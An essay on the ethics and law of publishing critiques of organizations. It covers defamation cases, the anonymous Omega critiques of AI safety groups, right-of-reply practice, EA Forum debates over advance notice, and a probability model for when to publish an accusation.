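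The Supreme Court explained recklessness in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read a union member's sworn statements on television. They accused a deputy sheriff of corrupt dealings with a union boss, and St. Amant had done almost nothing to check them. The Court ruled for him because recklessness requires the writer or speaker to have had serious doubts about the truth, and failing to investigate is not enough by itself. But it added that a claim of good faith would be unlikely to persuade anyone if the story rested entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, or if there were obvious reasons to doubt the informant.

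In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), an Ohio newspaper lost a libel case after printing a witness's accusation that a candidate for judge had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip in return for their help with an investigation. The reporters never interviewed the sister, and nobody listened to a recording the candidate had given them. The Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth is different from failing to look for it. A critic who turns down evidence that could settle the matter is therefore in a worse position than one who never thought to ask.

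Calling an accusation an opinion also does little to protect it. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) concerned a newspaper column implying that a high school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The Supreme Court held that labeling a statement as opinion is not enough to protect it, since "in my opinion he is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts that prove it. "We find this research weak" is fairly safe because nobody can prove it false, but "In our view the director misled donors" is not, because it implies a factual claim that can be disproved.

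These rules also apply to anonymous authors. The subject of a critique can ask an American court to order a website to identify a poster, though many courts first require evidence that the case has merit. Critics of organizations in Britain should be even more careful, because in England the writer must prove that a damaging statement is true. Very few forum disputes reach a court, and a critic can satisfy the law and still mislead readers. But the three cases reflect a sensible principle that writers are responsible for what they pass on, and more so if they had reason to doubt it.

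### The Omega critiques

In March 2023 an account named Omega published a long critique of Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that does technical AI safety research. In June it published another, of Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety that had raised about $10 million from investors. Omega had chosen organizations with more than $10 million a year in funding. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, the authors described themselves as two technical AI safety researchers, one with over four years' experience and one junior, along with others who knew the Bay Area community well. They wrote that signing their names would be "professionally unwise", and told readers not to assume the authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

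Much of the Redwood critique rested on public records. Redwood had received just over $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy, and about a third of the total went to Constellation, a shared office Redwood ran for people from several organizations. The authors thought this was a lot for a young organization that had few experienced machine learning researchers and had let some of its more experienced ones go. Conferences had accepted only two of its papers. The authors called the output underwhelming for the money and rated Redwood's best paper no higher than one by two PhD students. They also pointed out that one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board.

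Anonymity did little harm to this part of the critique. Readers could look up the grants and read the papers, and people who knew the work argued with the critique under the post. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that the authors' method would make any ambitious research program look bad in its early years. He also defended the ability of one of Redwood's leaders, and some of the authors changed their minds on that point. Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, shared many of the concerns, including the concern about Redwood's rate of output, but had important disagreements with other parts.

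The authors had heard of people at Redwood losing their jobs after something went wrong in their lives, of frequent burnout, and of work trials that lasted up to four months. They also reported complaints about Constellation, including that more than ten people, five of them members, felt pressure to defer to others there. Readers could not tell whether these people had spoken to one another, or whether the authors were among them. When one reader objected that every organization puts some pressure on people to behave in certain ways, the authors explained that they meant people feeling they had to fit in with funders and senior staff, for example in conversations at lunch.

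On the day of publication, Omega went back to the main contributor to the passage on Constellation and removed one complaint because the contributor said that the incident behind it had not happened there. An editor who insisted on knowing how each source knew each thing would probably have caught this beforehand. Omega's non-technical author, who did most of the writing, later conceded, "I didn't scrutinize some contributions as thoroughly as I should have", and promised to show future drafts to five to ten outside experts, including some likely to disagree.

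The comments supplied a little first-hand evidence. One person wrote that Redwood had ended their short-term contract by automated email and that several staff had not replied to their questions about it. After talking to one of Redwood's leaders, the same person added that it seemed to have been a communication problem. Redwood was able to respond to this account, but the critique gave only a number for the other former employees.

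Omega also invited readers to submit their views of Redwood through an anonymous form, and planned to add them to the comments. People who used the form would not have been anonymous sources in the newsroom sense, because even the authors would not have known who they were. Their submissions would have been very similar to the unverified phone call in *St. Amant*.

### Claims that only the authors could check

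The Conjecture critique relied more on private sources and was received much more harshly. It called most of the company's research low quality, advised people to prefer jobs at most other AI safety organizations, and opposed further funding until Conjecture addressed the authors' main concerns. The most damaging allegation was that Conjecture and its chief executive described the company differently to different audiences. They supposedly talked about products to investors and safety to safety funders, and exaggerated the company's standing among researchers to government officials. The authors said they could not give details because their sources had asked for confidentiality, and acknowledged that this would make it hard for Conjecture to respond.

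Redwood and Conjecture had both seen drafts. Redwood sent corrections, while Conjecture's management called its draft a hit piece and declined to go through it point by point. Management also said that most of the content came from a private discussion in 2022 between Conjecture and a group of people who helped to distribute grants. They wrote that either somebody had leaked this discussion to the authors or one of the authors had taken part in it, and that the critique disclosed neither. The authors denied that the discussion was their main source and said that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. They removed one conversation and some figures about growth plans but did not say how they had obtained them. A full answer might have identified one of the authors, whereas a newspaper using an anonymous source can at least say that its reporter did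 not take part in the discussion.

Readers pressed Omega hardest on its claim about the investors. Omega replied that multiple sources had reported the mismatch, and that they had spoken to either investors or Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations. The sources were therefore relaying what others had told them, and two of them could have been relaying the same conversation. The critic who raised the point had asked current and former Conjecture staff, who told him that the chief executive had been very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risks from AI. Both accounts were secondhand, and readers had no way to tell which was right. Omega remained confident in its sources but accepted that readers might reasonably discount the claim.

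A forum user known as JWS complained that the confidential sources left readers with little more than the authors' word against Conjecture's. Omega answered that it found its sources credible because it believed the people who had brought them forward had high integrity. This reads as though some of the reports had passed through an intermediary. If so, readers were relying on an unknown author's trust in an unknown intermediary's trust in an unknown source. JWS replied that Omega was clearly acting in good faith, but that any trust the authors had earned in the field "can't be used to vouch for these claims" while they stayed anonymous.

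The allegation about government officials was weaker than it first looked. A LessWrong reader asked what Omega meant by saying that Conjecture's staff posed as experts with stature in the field. Omega replied that it did not consider them experts on the level of leading researchers elsewhere, mainly because it thought their research was poor. It based the point about stature on conversations with senior researchers. Neither answer concerned anything Conjecture had told an official. The reports of such meetings may have been accurate, but "misrepresented" suggests a false statement of fact, and Omega mostly described a difference of opinion about how good Conjecture was. The Associated Press keeps opinion out of anonymous material partly to avoid this sort of confusion.

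Someone with a throwaway account then demanded that all the Omega authors immediately disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. The poster compared the critiques to slander, and also suggested that a small panel of trusted people from different organizations privately check an anonymous critic's credentials and interests. Readers heavily downvoted the post. One commenter said that if people needed anonymity even to criticize Omega, Omega's fear of signing was probably justified. The poster replied that they would gladly submit to the panel's check.

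Omega had already said that it published anonymously to protect itself against retaliation, and that this meant giving up any credit for the work. In July the authors added an introduction to the series, in which they explained their methods and repeated the warning about bias, but did not specify any interest. They also acknowledged that when they were the primary source for a claim, they often could not say so without risking exposure. Some of the unnamed witnesses may therefore have been the authors, so a reader who added the authors' opinion to the sources' reports could have counted the same evidence twice.

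The demand for full disclosure was unreasonable, since a list of employers and funders would have identified the authors in a field this small. But the Conjecture critique named several organizations as better places to work, and the authors could have said whether any of them had worked for one. The panel was a better idea than its reception suggests, because it would have served the same role as a newspaper editor who knows an anonymous source's name. One respected person, writing under their own name, could also have confirmed that the authors were who they said they were and had heard the main allegations from people with direct knowledge. However, each additional person who knows the authors' identities may leak them, and a respected person in AI safety quite possibly has ties to the organization being criticized.

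The authors made themselves accountable in other ways. They answered dozens of comments, recorded their edits, softened their advice about working at Conjecture, and urged readers to consult people they trusted. In reflections posted by Omega, the main writer thought that anonymity had improved the first critique because less ego was involved and there was no reputation to protect. The writer also took the criticism hard and suspected that commenters would have been gentler with a named author. Omega announced that the next critique would be of Anthropic, but it does not appear among the account's posts, and a reader later told Omega they were sorry the series had stopped.

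### What readers make of a missing name

Researchers have tested how unnamed sources affect trust, usually by showing people versions of a news story that identify their sources differently and asking how believable each version is. Sternadori and Thorson found in 2009 that anonymous sources reduced the credibility of the stories they tested, and Pjesivac and Rui reported a similar effect in 2014 with American and Chinese readers. A 2007 study by Smith found no clear effect.

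This research is of limited use to a critic. It measures whether readers believe a story less, not whether they should, and a reader who discounts every anonymous claim by the same amount will doubt the true ones along with the false. The studies also concern news stories, in which a publication still vouches for the source. If a story loses some credibility even then, a wholly anonymous critique of the same quality should lose more, but Omega's two posts do not settle whether it does. They had the same authors, yet readers objected far more to the second, which suggests that the type of claim mattered at least as much as the anonymity.

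### Signed resignations

Some of the people who know most about an organization sign their criticism, usually after they have left. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported that month in its newsletter, AISN #81. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

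Readers can confirm that Robinson held the job, consider what a person in that job would have seen, and ask whether either critic stood to gain from leaving publicly. They could do none of this with Omega's statements. The companies also know whom they are answering and can dispute particular points.

However, signing a critique does not corroborate its claims. The same newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, while considering current models low-risk. His estimate lends some support to Coxon's warning about extinction, but none to the accusation that the companies were behaving irresponsibly. To support that accusation, a reader would want accounts of particular decisions, confirmed by documents or colleagues.

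Signing is also easier for some people than for others. Coxon and Robinson had already given up their jobs, though OpenAI's exit agreements once discouraged even former employees from criticizing the company. A researcher who needs next year's grant from a funder close to the subject has more reason to stay anonymous. If that researcher's evidence consists of things they saw, they would usually do better to take it to a named author than to publish it from a new account. This doesn't apply to opinions, because readers' interest in an opinion depends on who holds it. The judgment "broken" interested people because the person who made it had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports.

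## Right of reply before publication

Nonlinear's founders asked Lightcone to delay publication by a week, and Lightcone refused. Investigative reporters often get such requests, and most newsrooms handle them through a procedure that starts earlier than the last few days before publication. British broadcasters have one of the more detailed written versions of this procedure.

### The letter, the deadline and the answer

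Under the Broadcasting Code of Ofcom, Britain's television and radio regulator, a broadcaster that alleges wrongdoing or incompetence should normally give those concerned an "appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". The BBC's Editorial Guidelines apply the same presumption to any strong and damaging critique of a person or institution, which would cover Pace's post and both of Omega's. The broadcasters' rules apply before publication, but in some countries, including Brazil, "right of reply" also means a legal right to have an answer published afterwards.

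The reporter usually begins by sending the subject a letter that sets a deadline for reply and lists each allegation in enough detail for an informed answer. BBC staff must keep a record of whom they approached, when, and the main points of the exchange.

A request for comment is almost useless if it leaves out the details of the allegations. In 2014 Rolling Stone asked a University of Virginia fraternity to comment on allegations of a serious assault without giving the details, and it later retracted the story. The fraternity later said it had held no social event on the weekend of the alleged assault. Reviewers from Columbia's journalism school thought a fuller request might have led the fraternity to challenge the account before publication.

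Reporters generally send the subject of an article the allegations but not the draft. A subject who has the full text can argue over word choices and may be able to identify a source from a small detail.

Neither Ofcom nor the BBC sets a fixed number of days for a reply. A reporter on a daily story may allow a few hours, while a team that has spent months on an investigation will often allow a week or more. A BBC journalist who wants to broadcast a serious allegation without seeking a reply needs approval from senior editors and a reason such as a legal obstacle or a danger to the public.

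Publishing an accusation without first contacting its subject can have serious consequences. In November 2012 the BBC program Newsnight broadcast a man's accusation against a politician without naming or contacting the politician. People online soon worked out who it was. The accuser then saw a photograph of the politician and said he had the wrong man, a mistake that a phone call to the politician before the broadcast would probably have exposed. The BBC paid £185,000 in damages, and its director-general resigned.

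When someone replies to an allegation, the BBC expects its journalists to report the relevant parts fairly and accurately, normally in the same program as the allegation. If the subject declines to comment, the BBC tells the audience. Pace reported the founders' answers, but he used only half of Spartz's message, and the fairness requirement is meant to prevent that kind of selective use.

The subject's answer may also contain new evidence, such as a contract or a bank statement. The reporter has to check it, because the Ofcom code requires broadcasters to take reasonable care not to disregard material facts in a way that is unfair to the subject. The reporter may then drop the allegation, reword it, or publish it alongside the document. If the reporter can't finish checking before the deadline, the careful course is to postpone that allegation, though not necessarily the whole story. The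 reporter also has to send the subject any new allegation that comes out of the exchange.

The right of reply does not give the subject a veto over publication. Reporters ask for a reply because the subject knows things they don't, and the subject's answer serves that purpose. A subject who could also block publication would block accurate stories along with false ones. Some evaluators who work inside AI companies let the company redact confidential material from their reports in return for access, but an outside critic doesn't gain access by asking for a reply. Since *Bonnard v Perryman* in 1891, English judges have also generally refused to block a publication before trial if the publisher intends to prove that it is true.

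### What English law offers a publisher who asks

Under English law, a critic must prove that a damaging statement is true, which is often impossible when the evidence is a frightened person's memory. Critics who published responsibly have another defense, and asking for comment helps them qualify for it.

This defense came from *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999). Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, sued over a Sunday Times article that accused him of misleading parliament. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that a newspaper might be protected even if it could not prove its allegation. Lord Nicholls listed ten matters for a court to consider:

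- how serious the allegation was
- how far the subject was a matter of public concern
- who the source was, and whether the source had direct knowledge, a grudge or a payment
- what the publisher did to verify the information
- the status of the information, for instance whether a respected investigation had already examined it
- how urgent the matter was
- whether the publisher sought the claimant's comment
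- whether the article gave the gist of the claimant's side
- the tone of the article
- the circumstances of publication, including its timing

The Sunday Times lost largely because its British edition left out the explanation Reynolds gave to parliament. Lord Nicholls added that approaching the claimant would not always be necessary.

*Jameel v Wall Street Journal Europe* (2006) resembles the Nonlinear dispute quite closely. The newspaper reported that the Saudi central bank was monitoring bank accounts at the request of the United States, and named a Saudi businessman's group of companies. A reporter phoned the group the evening before publication. Its representative asked for a day's delay because the businessman was abroad, but the newspaper refused. The House of Lords still found for the newspaper. The monitoring was secret, so the businessman could hardly have said more than that he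 knew nothing. By that reasoning, refusing a delay matters much more when the subject is offering documents, as Nonlinear's founders were.

Parliament replaced the Reynolds defense with section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013. The defendant now has to show that the statement concerned a matter of public interest and that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. The court considers all the circumstances and allows for editorial judgment.

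Judges still use Lord Nicholls's list as a guide, but not as a checklist. *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020) concerned a Polish-language newspaper in London that had not asked a businessman for his side. The Supreme Court thought "requirement" was too strong a word for inviting comment before publication, but said that a court would always at least consider a failure to do so, and that the failure might be enough to defeat the defense.

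The courts expect less checking from people who are not journalists. In *Economou v de Freitas* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld the public interest defense for a bereaved father who had criticized prosecutors in statements to the media. He did not have to make every inquiry expected of the reporters he spoke to. This gives unpaid critics only limited reassurance, because the father reached the public through reporters, while a forum author publishes directly.

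So the law rewards asking for a reply but doesn't require it. In 2011, Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the News of the World, argued at the European Court of Human Rights that Britain should oblige newspapers to warn people before exposing their private lives. The court declined to require this because any such duty would need an exception for stories in the public interest, and penalties heavy enough to enforce it could deter legitimate reporting. People on the EA Forum have had much the same argument about a duty that would be enforced by downvotes at most.

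### From a blog post to a statement by the moderators

In *Run Posts By Orgs* (March 2023), Kaufman argued that critics within effective altruism should let an organization review a draft unless the matter is very urgent, and that a week is generally enough. An organization that gets no warning must either drop its other work to write an answer over the weekend or answer after most readers have moved on. He granted that surprise gives critics a tactical advantage, but thought that was the wrong aim for people trying to find the truth together.

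Kaufman asked very little of the critic beyond the warning. The critic may edit the draft in light of the reply, or publish it unchanged and offer to discuss it in the comments. If a key person is away, it is polite to wait a bit longer, but the critic can refuse if the organization keeps pushing the date back. After early readers objected, Kaufman added that he did not mean the proposal for critics who fear retaliation, or for those who have had a bad experience with an organization and want nothing more to do with it.

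Kaufman's good example was a critic who disputed the Happier Lives Institute's estimate of how much therapy benefits a patient's household. The critic sent the institute a draft beforehand, and the institute published a detailed response at the same time as the critique. His bad example, which he at first left out to avoid singling out its author, was a post questioning a $1.6 million climate grant by the charity Founders Pledge. Kaufman thought the post read like an exposé of a corrupt grant, and that many readers would have formed a wrong opinion if Founders Pledge had not answered quickly. A LessWrong reader of the same post saw only a dull account of a search that had found nothing. Authors often cannot tell how accusatory they sound, and this is a fairly good reason to let the subject read a draft first.

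Readers on the EA Forum and LessWrong responded differently to the proposal. According to a comment on the EA Forum copy of *Run Posts By Orgs*, the post at one point had 171 karma and 5 comments there, compared with 19 karma and 69 comments on LessWrong.

In June 2023 a member of the EA Forum's staff published a practical guide there to doing what Kaufman suggested. The guide tentatively recommends giving the subject a week or two to respond, with a specific date and an offer to consider a slightly later one. It includes two template emails. The first is for critics who don't plan to change their draft and just want to give the subject time to prepare a comment. The second is for critics who will correct errors if the subject points them out by a stated date, and it includes a warning that the critic may manage only one exchange. Critics who want to stay anonymous can contact the subject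 from a pseudonymous account.

The guide allows exceptions for urgent matters and for subjects who are likely to act in bad faith or put pressure on the critic. It recommends contact more strongly when the post contains very personal information or something close to an unverified rumor.

The forum's moderators published their own statement on April 28, 2025. They encouraged critics to contact the subject and, where possible, to give enough notice for the subject's reply to appear with the post, either as footnotes or as a comment written in advance. They were mainly concerned with criticism that could damage a reputation if read without a response. They called these "practices" rather than norms, and said they would not ban anyone or take down a post for ignoring them.

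They also offered to have a moderator contact the subject on the critic's behalf, or collect the subject's comments on the draft and publish the two together as a dialogue. This could save a volunteer several hours and some unpleasant emails. It is less useful to a critic who is afraid, because the subject is still warned. The forum also belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and several of Pace's interviewees did not want the Centre's complaints team to hear what they had told him.

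Jason, a forum user who works as a public-sector lawyer, replied that this called for a poll and, before anyone had voted, guessed that the median voter would be about 70% of the way toward supporting notice in almost all cases. Jason then set up the *Poll*, which defined meaningful notice as enough time to give the organization a reasonable chance to reply when the criticism appears, though not necessarily as much time as it would like. A second question asked how much notice was right for an organization with about seven full-time staff, on a scale with a midpoint of roughly a week.

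Voters who explained their answers disagreed. One proposed three weeks, since staff may be on holiday for two. Another thought two weeks was plenty for a few paragraphs pointing out a specific error, and that anything longer was onerous for the critic. A third wanted as little friction as possible and thought the forum should change its software if readers miss late replies.

Jason's scope also excluded commentary on anything the subject had recently published or done. When a commenter raised Mechanize, a company that former employees of the research organization Epoch AI founded to automate work, Jason answered that it fell under this exclusion. People who announce a company like that should expect criticism the same week.

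Jason would also have waived notice for criticism of Anthropic executives' statements about their ties to effective altruism, because the executives were never going to defend themselves on the forum. This seems too generous to the critic. An email to a company's press office takes a few minutes, and readers learn something even from a refusal to comment.

### A deadline of 24 hours

Vetted Causes, a volunteer group that reviews animal charities, left an unusually complete record of advance notice going wrong. It had published two reviews without contacting the charities, and readers urged it to do better. In March 2025 it told one of those charities, Sinergia Animal, that it would share its next article with them at least 24 hours before publication, or earlier if they preferred.

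Sinergia's director replied the next day. She asked to see drafts and wrote that, after reviewing them, Sinergia would say how much time it needed. Vetted Causes did not treat this as a request about deadlines. It scheduled a call, then demanded that everyone attending consent in writing to being recorded, and the director canceled. On April 4, Vetted Causes announced that it would publish on April 10. It sent the article on the morning of April 9, without most of the citations, and the director objected that afternoon.

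In *Request for Guidance*, Vetted Causes (2025) asked the forum whether it could go ahead with publication, since nobody had objected until the last day and its team had stayed up past 5 a.m. to meet the date. Jason advised against it because 24 hours was too short, regardless of what was in the emails. Kaufman read the emails and found the request that Vetted Causes had missed. He thought the group should have offered about a week from the start, given a date, and made clear whether it was willing to change the article. Vetted Causes postponed publication.

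Vetted Causes gave Sinergia the 24 hours it had promised, but Sinergia could do little in a day without citations. Judging by the emails, two parties can also easily believe they have agreed on a timetable when they have not. A first message giving the publication date, the date the draft would arrive and the last day for corrections would have prevented most of the trouble.

### Objections, and the reply that notice is not negotiation

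Kaufman accepted that the community would lose a few good posts under his proposal. Some people, including him, are strongly motivated by the prospect of publishing soon after writing, and he knew from experience that he could not always finish a post if he had to wait a week. Review can also use up a critic's time. In December 2021 he drafted *Research Deprioritizing External Communication* (2022) and sent it to Leverage Research, the organization it discussed. Leverage pointed out errors and omissions, which he fixed. But the emails ran to more than 10,000 words over three weeks, he ran out of time and motivation, and he did not publish the post until October 2022.

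The guide's author also worried about such cases and called long delays nearly silent vetoes. The subject never forbids publication but keeps raising points to discuss until the critic gives up. A critic can prevent this by setting a fixed publication date and refusing to negotiate. Jason recalled that people who favor contact have generally considered notification sufficient. By that standard, Kaufman could have corrected the errors after the first exchange and published in January. Notice then requires only one email and a week's wait. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how likely a reply is to change the post and how much harm continues in the meantime.

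Giving an organization notice without negotiating doesn't help a critic who is afraid of it. Kaufman's exception for frightened critics covers this case in principle, but a member of Lightcone's staff pointed out that frightened people are often afraid to admit it. If everyone else gives notice, a former employee who doesn't has in effect accused the organization of being dangerous. Kaufman also makes an exception for people who want no more contact. This partly solves the problem because using that exception accuses nobody, but it works only if readers accept it without demanding details.

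Even a cooperative organization may mishandle a draft. One commenter on Kaufman's proposal was happy to write to GiveWell, which has answered critics with detailed replies and cash prizes, but not to another organization that the commenter accused of breaking a request for confidentiality. Another forum user described an organization that promised confidentiality and then forwarded the draft to the person the author wanted to keep it from, which the user believed was an honest mistake. Critics should probably assume that anything they send will circulate, and leave out whatever could identify a source.

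In *Arguing without warning*, the blogger dynomight rejects giving advance notice of criticism, even between friends. Dynomight argues that careful criticism is already scarce because checking someone else's work brings little glory, so adding any extra step is a mistake. Dynomight also thinks people should settle misunderstandings in public. If a critic raises an objection privately and drops it after the author answers, readers who would have found the answer unconvincing never learn of the objection. The answer also never reaches readers who had the same objection and would have accepted it. Even when contacting the author is easy, dynomight would argue without warning to keep contact from becoming an obligation, but hesitates somewhat over the case of a famous columnist who criticizes a high school student.

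For disagreement with published work I find this hard to answer.

When a text misleads people, the text itself needs correcting, and everybody can read it. An allegation about conduct is different because the decisive facts are often in the subject's files. Notifying the subject before publication also preserves the public argument, because a critic who learns of a misunderstanding can still publish both the original suspicion and the subject's response. Some forum writers print the subject's answers in boxes inside their own posts.

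Before the Sinergia dispute, Vetted Causes had raised two less common objections to advance notice in *Request for Guidance*. A charity warned of a bad review might alter the web pages that the review cites, or correct its mistakes just before publication and then dismiss the review as out of date. Commenters told the group to save the pages in a public archive before contacting the charity, and to report that the charity made its corrections only after hearing from the reviewer. A critic should also download important files, because archives can be incomplete. One had saved only the first tab of a spreadsheet.

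A fundraiser for another animal charity, however, said that the charity published no estimate of its own cost-effectiveness, essentially for fear of reviews like these, and that the reviews made the fundraiser more hesitant to start publishing one. If unannounced criticism leads organizations to publish less, later critics will have less to examine.

Jason suggested a sensible standard for critics who publish without first inviting a reply. They should give a reason specific to the case, such as overwhelming evidence, and lose credibility if the subject later gives an answer that changes the conclusion. This leaves the decision with the critic and lets readers judge it by the result. The standard should not apply in the same way to people describing their own mistreatment, who may have good reasons they cannot share.

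### How much notice suits which critique

A week's notice is a reasonable default for a critique that could damage a reputation, but a small organization may need longer. The head of a two-person charity told Vetted Causes that a critic's email had gone to spam while the other employee was on leave, so the charity first saw the critique on the forum. A critic who hears nothing should write again or try another address before treating silence as a refusal.

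The hardest case is alleged misconduct by a subject whom the sources fear, because the reasons for a full reply and for secrecy are both at their strongest. The critic can do most of the checking first, then send the subject only the allegations, with short notice but enough time to produce documents.

| Critique | What to send | Notice | Exceptions and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a published report | Nothing, or a courtesy copy of the draft | None needed; about a week if the critique could cost a small organization its funding | Respond at once to a new report or announcement |
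| Charge of incompetence | The draft, or a list of its factual claims | About a week; up to two for a very small staff | Correct clear errors, but do not agree to open-ended discussion |
| Alleged misconduct | Every allegation, with dates and details | At least a week, with a short extension if the subject identifies documents that bear on a serious claim | Archive the evidence first; publish the answer with the critique; shorten the notice if people are in immediate danger |
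| Source at risk | Only the allegations, without identifying details, after consulting the source | A few days, once other checking is complete | No notice expected from people describing their own experience; an outside author who gives none should tell readers and check the claims in other ways |

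## Proportionality between evidence, wording and harm

Once the subject has answered or the deadline has passed, the critic must decide how sure to be before making a claim, how strongly to word it, which private details to include, how prominently to present the claim, and what to urge readers to do. Journalists' codes cover most of these decisions, but only in general terms.

British newspapers that belong to the press regulator IPSO agree to follow the Editors' Code of Practice. Its first clause requires them to take care not to publish misleading information, "including headlines not supported by the text", and to distinguish conjecture from fact. In 2016 IPSO upheld Buckingham Palace's complaint about a front page in The Sun that read "Queen backs Brexit". The article reported criticism of the European Union that the Queen had supposedly voiced at a lunch in 2011, years before anyone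 had called a referendum. Pace's title, "Sharing Information About Nonlinear", was much more restrained.

The second clause protects people's health, home, family life and correspondence. Editors have to justify any intrusion, which they can do by showing that it served the public interest. The code has no public-interest exception for inaccuracy. In its 2014 code, the Society of Professional Journalists added that private people have a greater right to control information about themselves than people who seek power or attention. Neither code sets a threshold for how likely an accusation has to be before publication.

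### The 25% position

*Effective Aspersions* quotes Pace as saying he would be more likely to announce that he assigned a 25% probability to a "very terrible accusation" than to wait until he reached about 90%. TracingWoodgrains objected that this builds in a high tolerance for falsehood. If Pace's percentages are accurate, three out of four accusations he publishes at 25% will be false.

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that publishing a true claim brings a benefit B, mostly by keeping people out of trouble, and that publishing a false one does harm H, mostly to the subject. Staying silent counts as zero. If the claim has probability p of being true, publishing is worth

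pB − (1 − p)H

on average, which is positive when p is greater than H/(B + H). For that threshold to be 25%, H must be a third of B. For it to be 90%, H must be nine times B. So a critic who publishes at 25% and one who waits for 90% differ by a factor of 27 over how bad a false accusation is compared with how good a true one is. Neither Pace nor TracingWoodgrains put it this way, and TracingWoodgrains did not propose a percentage.

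Pace had a reason to think B was large. He wrote that it is best to share "serious and credible accusations early and fast", and that he was trying to catch bad actors before they became powerful. His example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. For years Bankman-Fried and his trading firm were minor figures in the community, and people already knew of several serious accusations against them. Pace thought Emerson Spartz was also ambitious and wanted a powerful role.

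Suppose a small organization has a 1% chance of becoming very large, in which case a warning that it is bad would be worth 100 times as much. That possibility doubles B, so a critic who needed 50% confidence now needs only 33%. But a good organization might also grow, and a false accusation could prevent that. The FTX argument therefore lowers the threshold only if a large bad organization does more harm than a large good one does good. After FTX, many people in the community would say it does, but Pace's argument would then apply to every ambitious founder.

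His critics were mainly concerned with H. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had urged forum readers to adopt the standards of investigative journalism, said the crux was "how bad it is to make public, false, potentially damaging claims about people". TracingWoodgrains called correction the bare minimum of damage control, because much of the damage remains afterward.

For most accusations against a named person, the harm of a false accusation (H) is probably at least as large as the benefit of a true one (B). Nonlinear hired few people, so a true warning would directly help only a handful of potential employees and partners, while a false one could exclude the founders from the community they worked in. Without the FTX argument, the harm seems unlikely to have been as little as a third of the benefit.

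### What the model omits

Silence counts as zero in the model, but Nonlinear was already losing opportunities because of rumors. According to *Effective Aspersions*, the Centre for Effective Altruism had stopped inviting Nonlinear's staff to present at conferences. Pace objected to secret processes in which people often don't know what they are accused of or why they are being punished. If the alternative to publishing is a rumor that the subject cannot answer, publishing does less additional harm. This is probably the best argument for a low threshold, though the critic could also tell the subject about the rumor and publish nothing.

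Even rational readers can do a lot of harm to an innocent subject. Suppose 20 people are considering a job at a nonprofit, and each has another offer that is about as good. A critic says publicly that there is a 25% chance the director is cruel. All 20 sensibly take the other job. If the director is not cruel, the nonprofit has still lost every applicant, although the critic stated the probability honestly and nobody misread it.

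If a long post contains 20 independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 12%, and the critic should expect about two to be false. A few errors therefore don't prove that the critic was careless. Errors matter most when they affect the most serious claims, so it makes sense for critics to require stronger evidence for those claims and spend their checking time on them.

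The model also assumes that the critic's probability is correct. Someone who has spent months with one side of a dispute may feel 90% sure but be right only 60% of the time. Finally, the model leaves out the critic's reputation. If a critic regularly publishes accusations with a 25% chance of being true, most of them will be false, and readers will learn to ignore the true ones too.

### Hedges, questions and disclaimers

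Pace's approach depends on readers treating 25% as 25%. Some experiments suggest that many of them won't. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed students headlines about unfamiliar people. Some headlines asserted something damaging, such as a link to the Mafia, while others only asked whether it was true. The questions left almost as bad an impression as the assertions, and even denials did some damage compared with neutral headlines. An untrustworthy source weakened the effect of assertions more than the effect of questions. So a critic who titles a post "Did this nonprofit mislead its donors?" may do nearly as much harm as one who says that it did.

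In 1993 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had students read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red, and told them that red meant false. Some students also had to watch for a particular digit while they read. Among these distracted students, those whose false statements made the crime sound worse recommended about 11 years in prison, compared with about 6 for those whose false statements made it sound milder. The false statements made little difference to students who read without distraction. Myrto Pantazi and colleagues reported in 2018 that labeled falsehoods affected judgments even without a distraction. People scrolling through a forum at work are probably distracted too, much like the students in Gilbert's distracted group.

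Readers do notice some kinds of uncertainty, particularly when the writer gives numbers. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that people who saw a numerical range around a statistic recognized that the figure was less certain, and trusted it only slightly less. Words convey uncertainty less well. David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from the UN's climate panel, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Many readers gave much lower estimates, even when they had the definition available. Printing the numbers next to the words helped. For conveying uncertainty, Pace's percentages are better than the usual "reportedly" and "allegedly".

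Expressing doubt can also make a writer more believable. Jakob Jensen found in 2008 that readers considered journalists more trustworthy when their reports on cancer research included the studies' limitations. The journalist Ezra Klein has worried that the rationalist habit of putting a confidence level at the top of an essay may have a similar effect. Readers may take the confidence level as a reason for caution, or they may decide that such a self-critical writer must be right. TracingWoodgrains thought Pace's opening warning had the second effect.

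None of these experiments tested a long accusation by a known member of a community, read by people who pride themselves on reasoning about probabilities. Forum readers may well do better than students. But most people who read about Nonlinear knew little else about it, much like the students reading about strangers, and such impressions can persist after a correction. A cautious critic should estimate H as if many readers will remember the accusation but not the percentage. If that raises H from a third of B to equal B, the threshold rises from 25% to 50%.

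### Two complaints out of how many

A critic who searches for complaints can also easily end up with far too high a probability that an organization is bad. Suppose a critic asks 15 former colleagues about an organization. Each has a 10% chance of having a serious complaint if the organization is ordinary and a 40% chance if it is bad. The critic will then find at least two complaints 45% of the time if it is ordinary and over 99% of the time if it is bad. Finding them only about doubles the odds that the organization is bad, so a reader who started with a 20% probability should raise it to about 36%.

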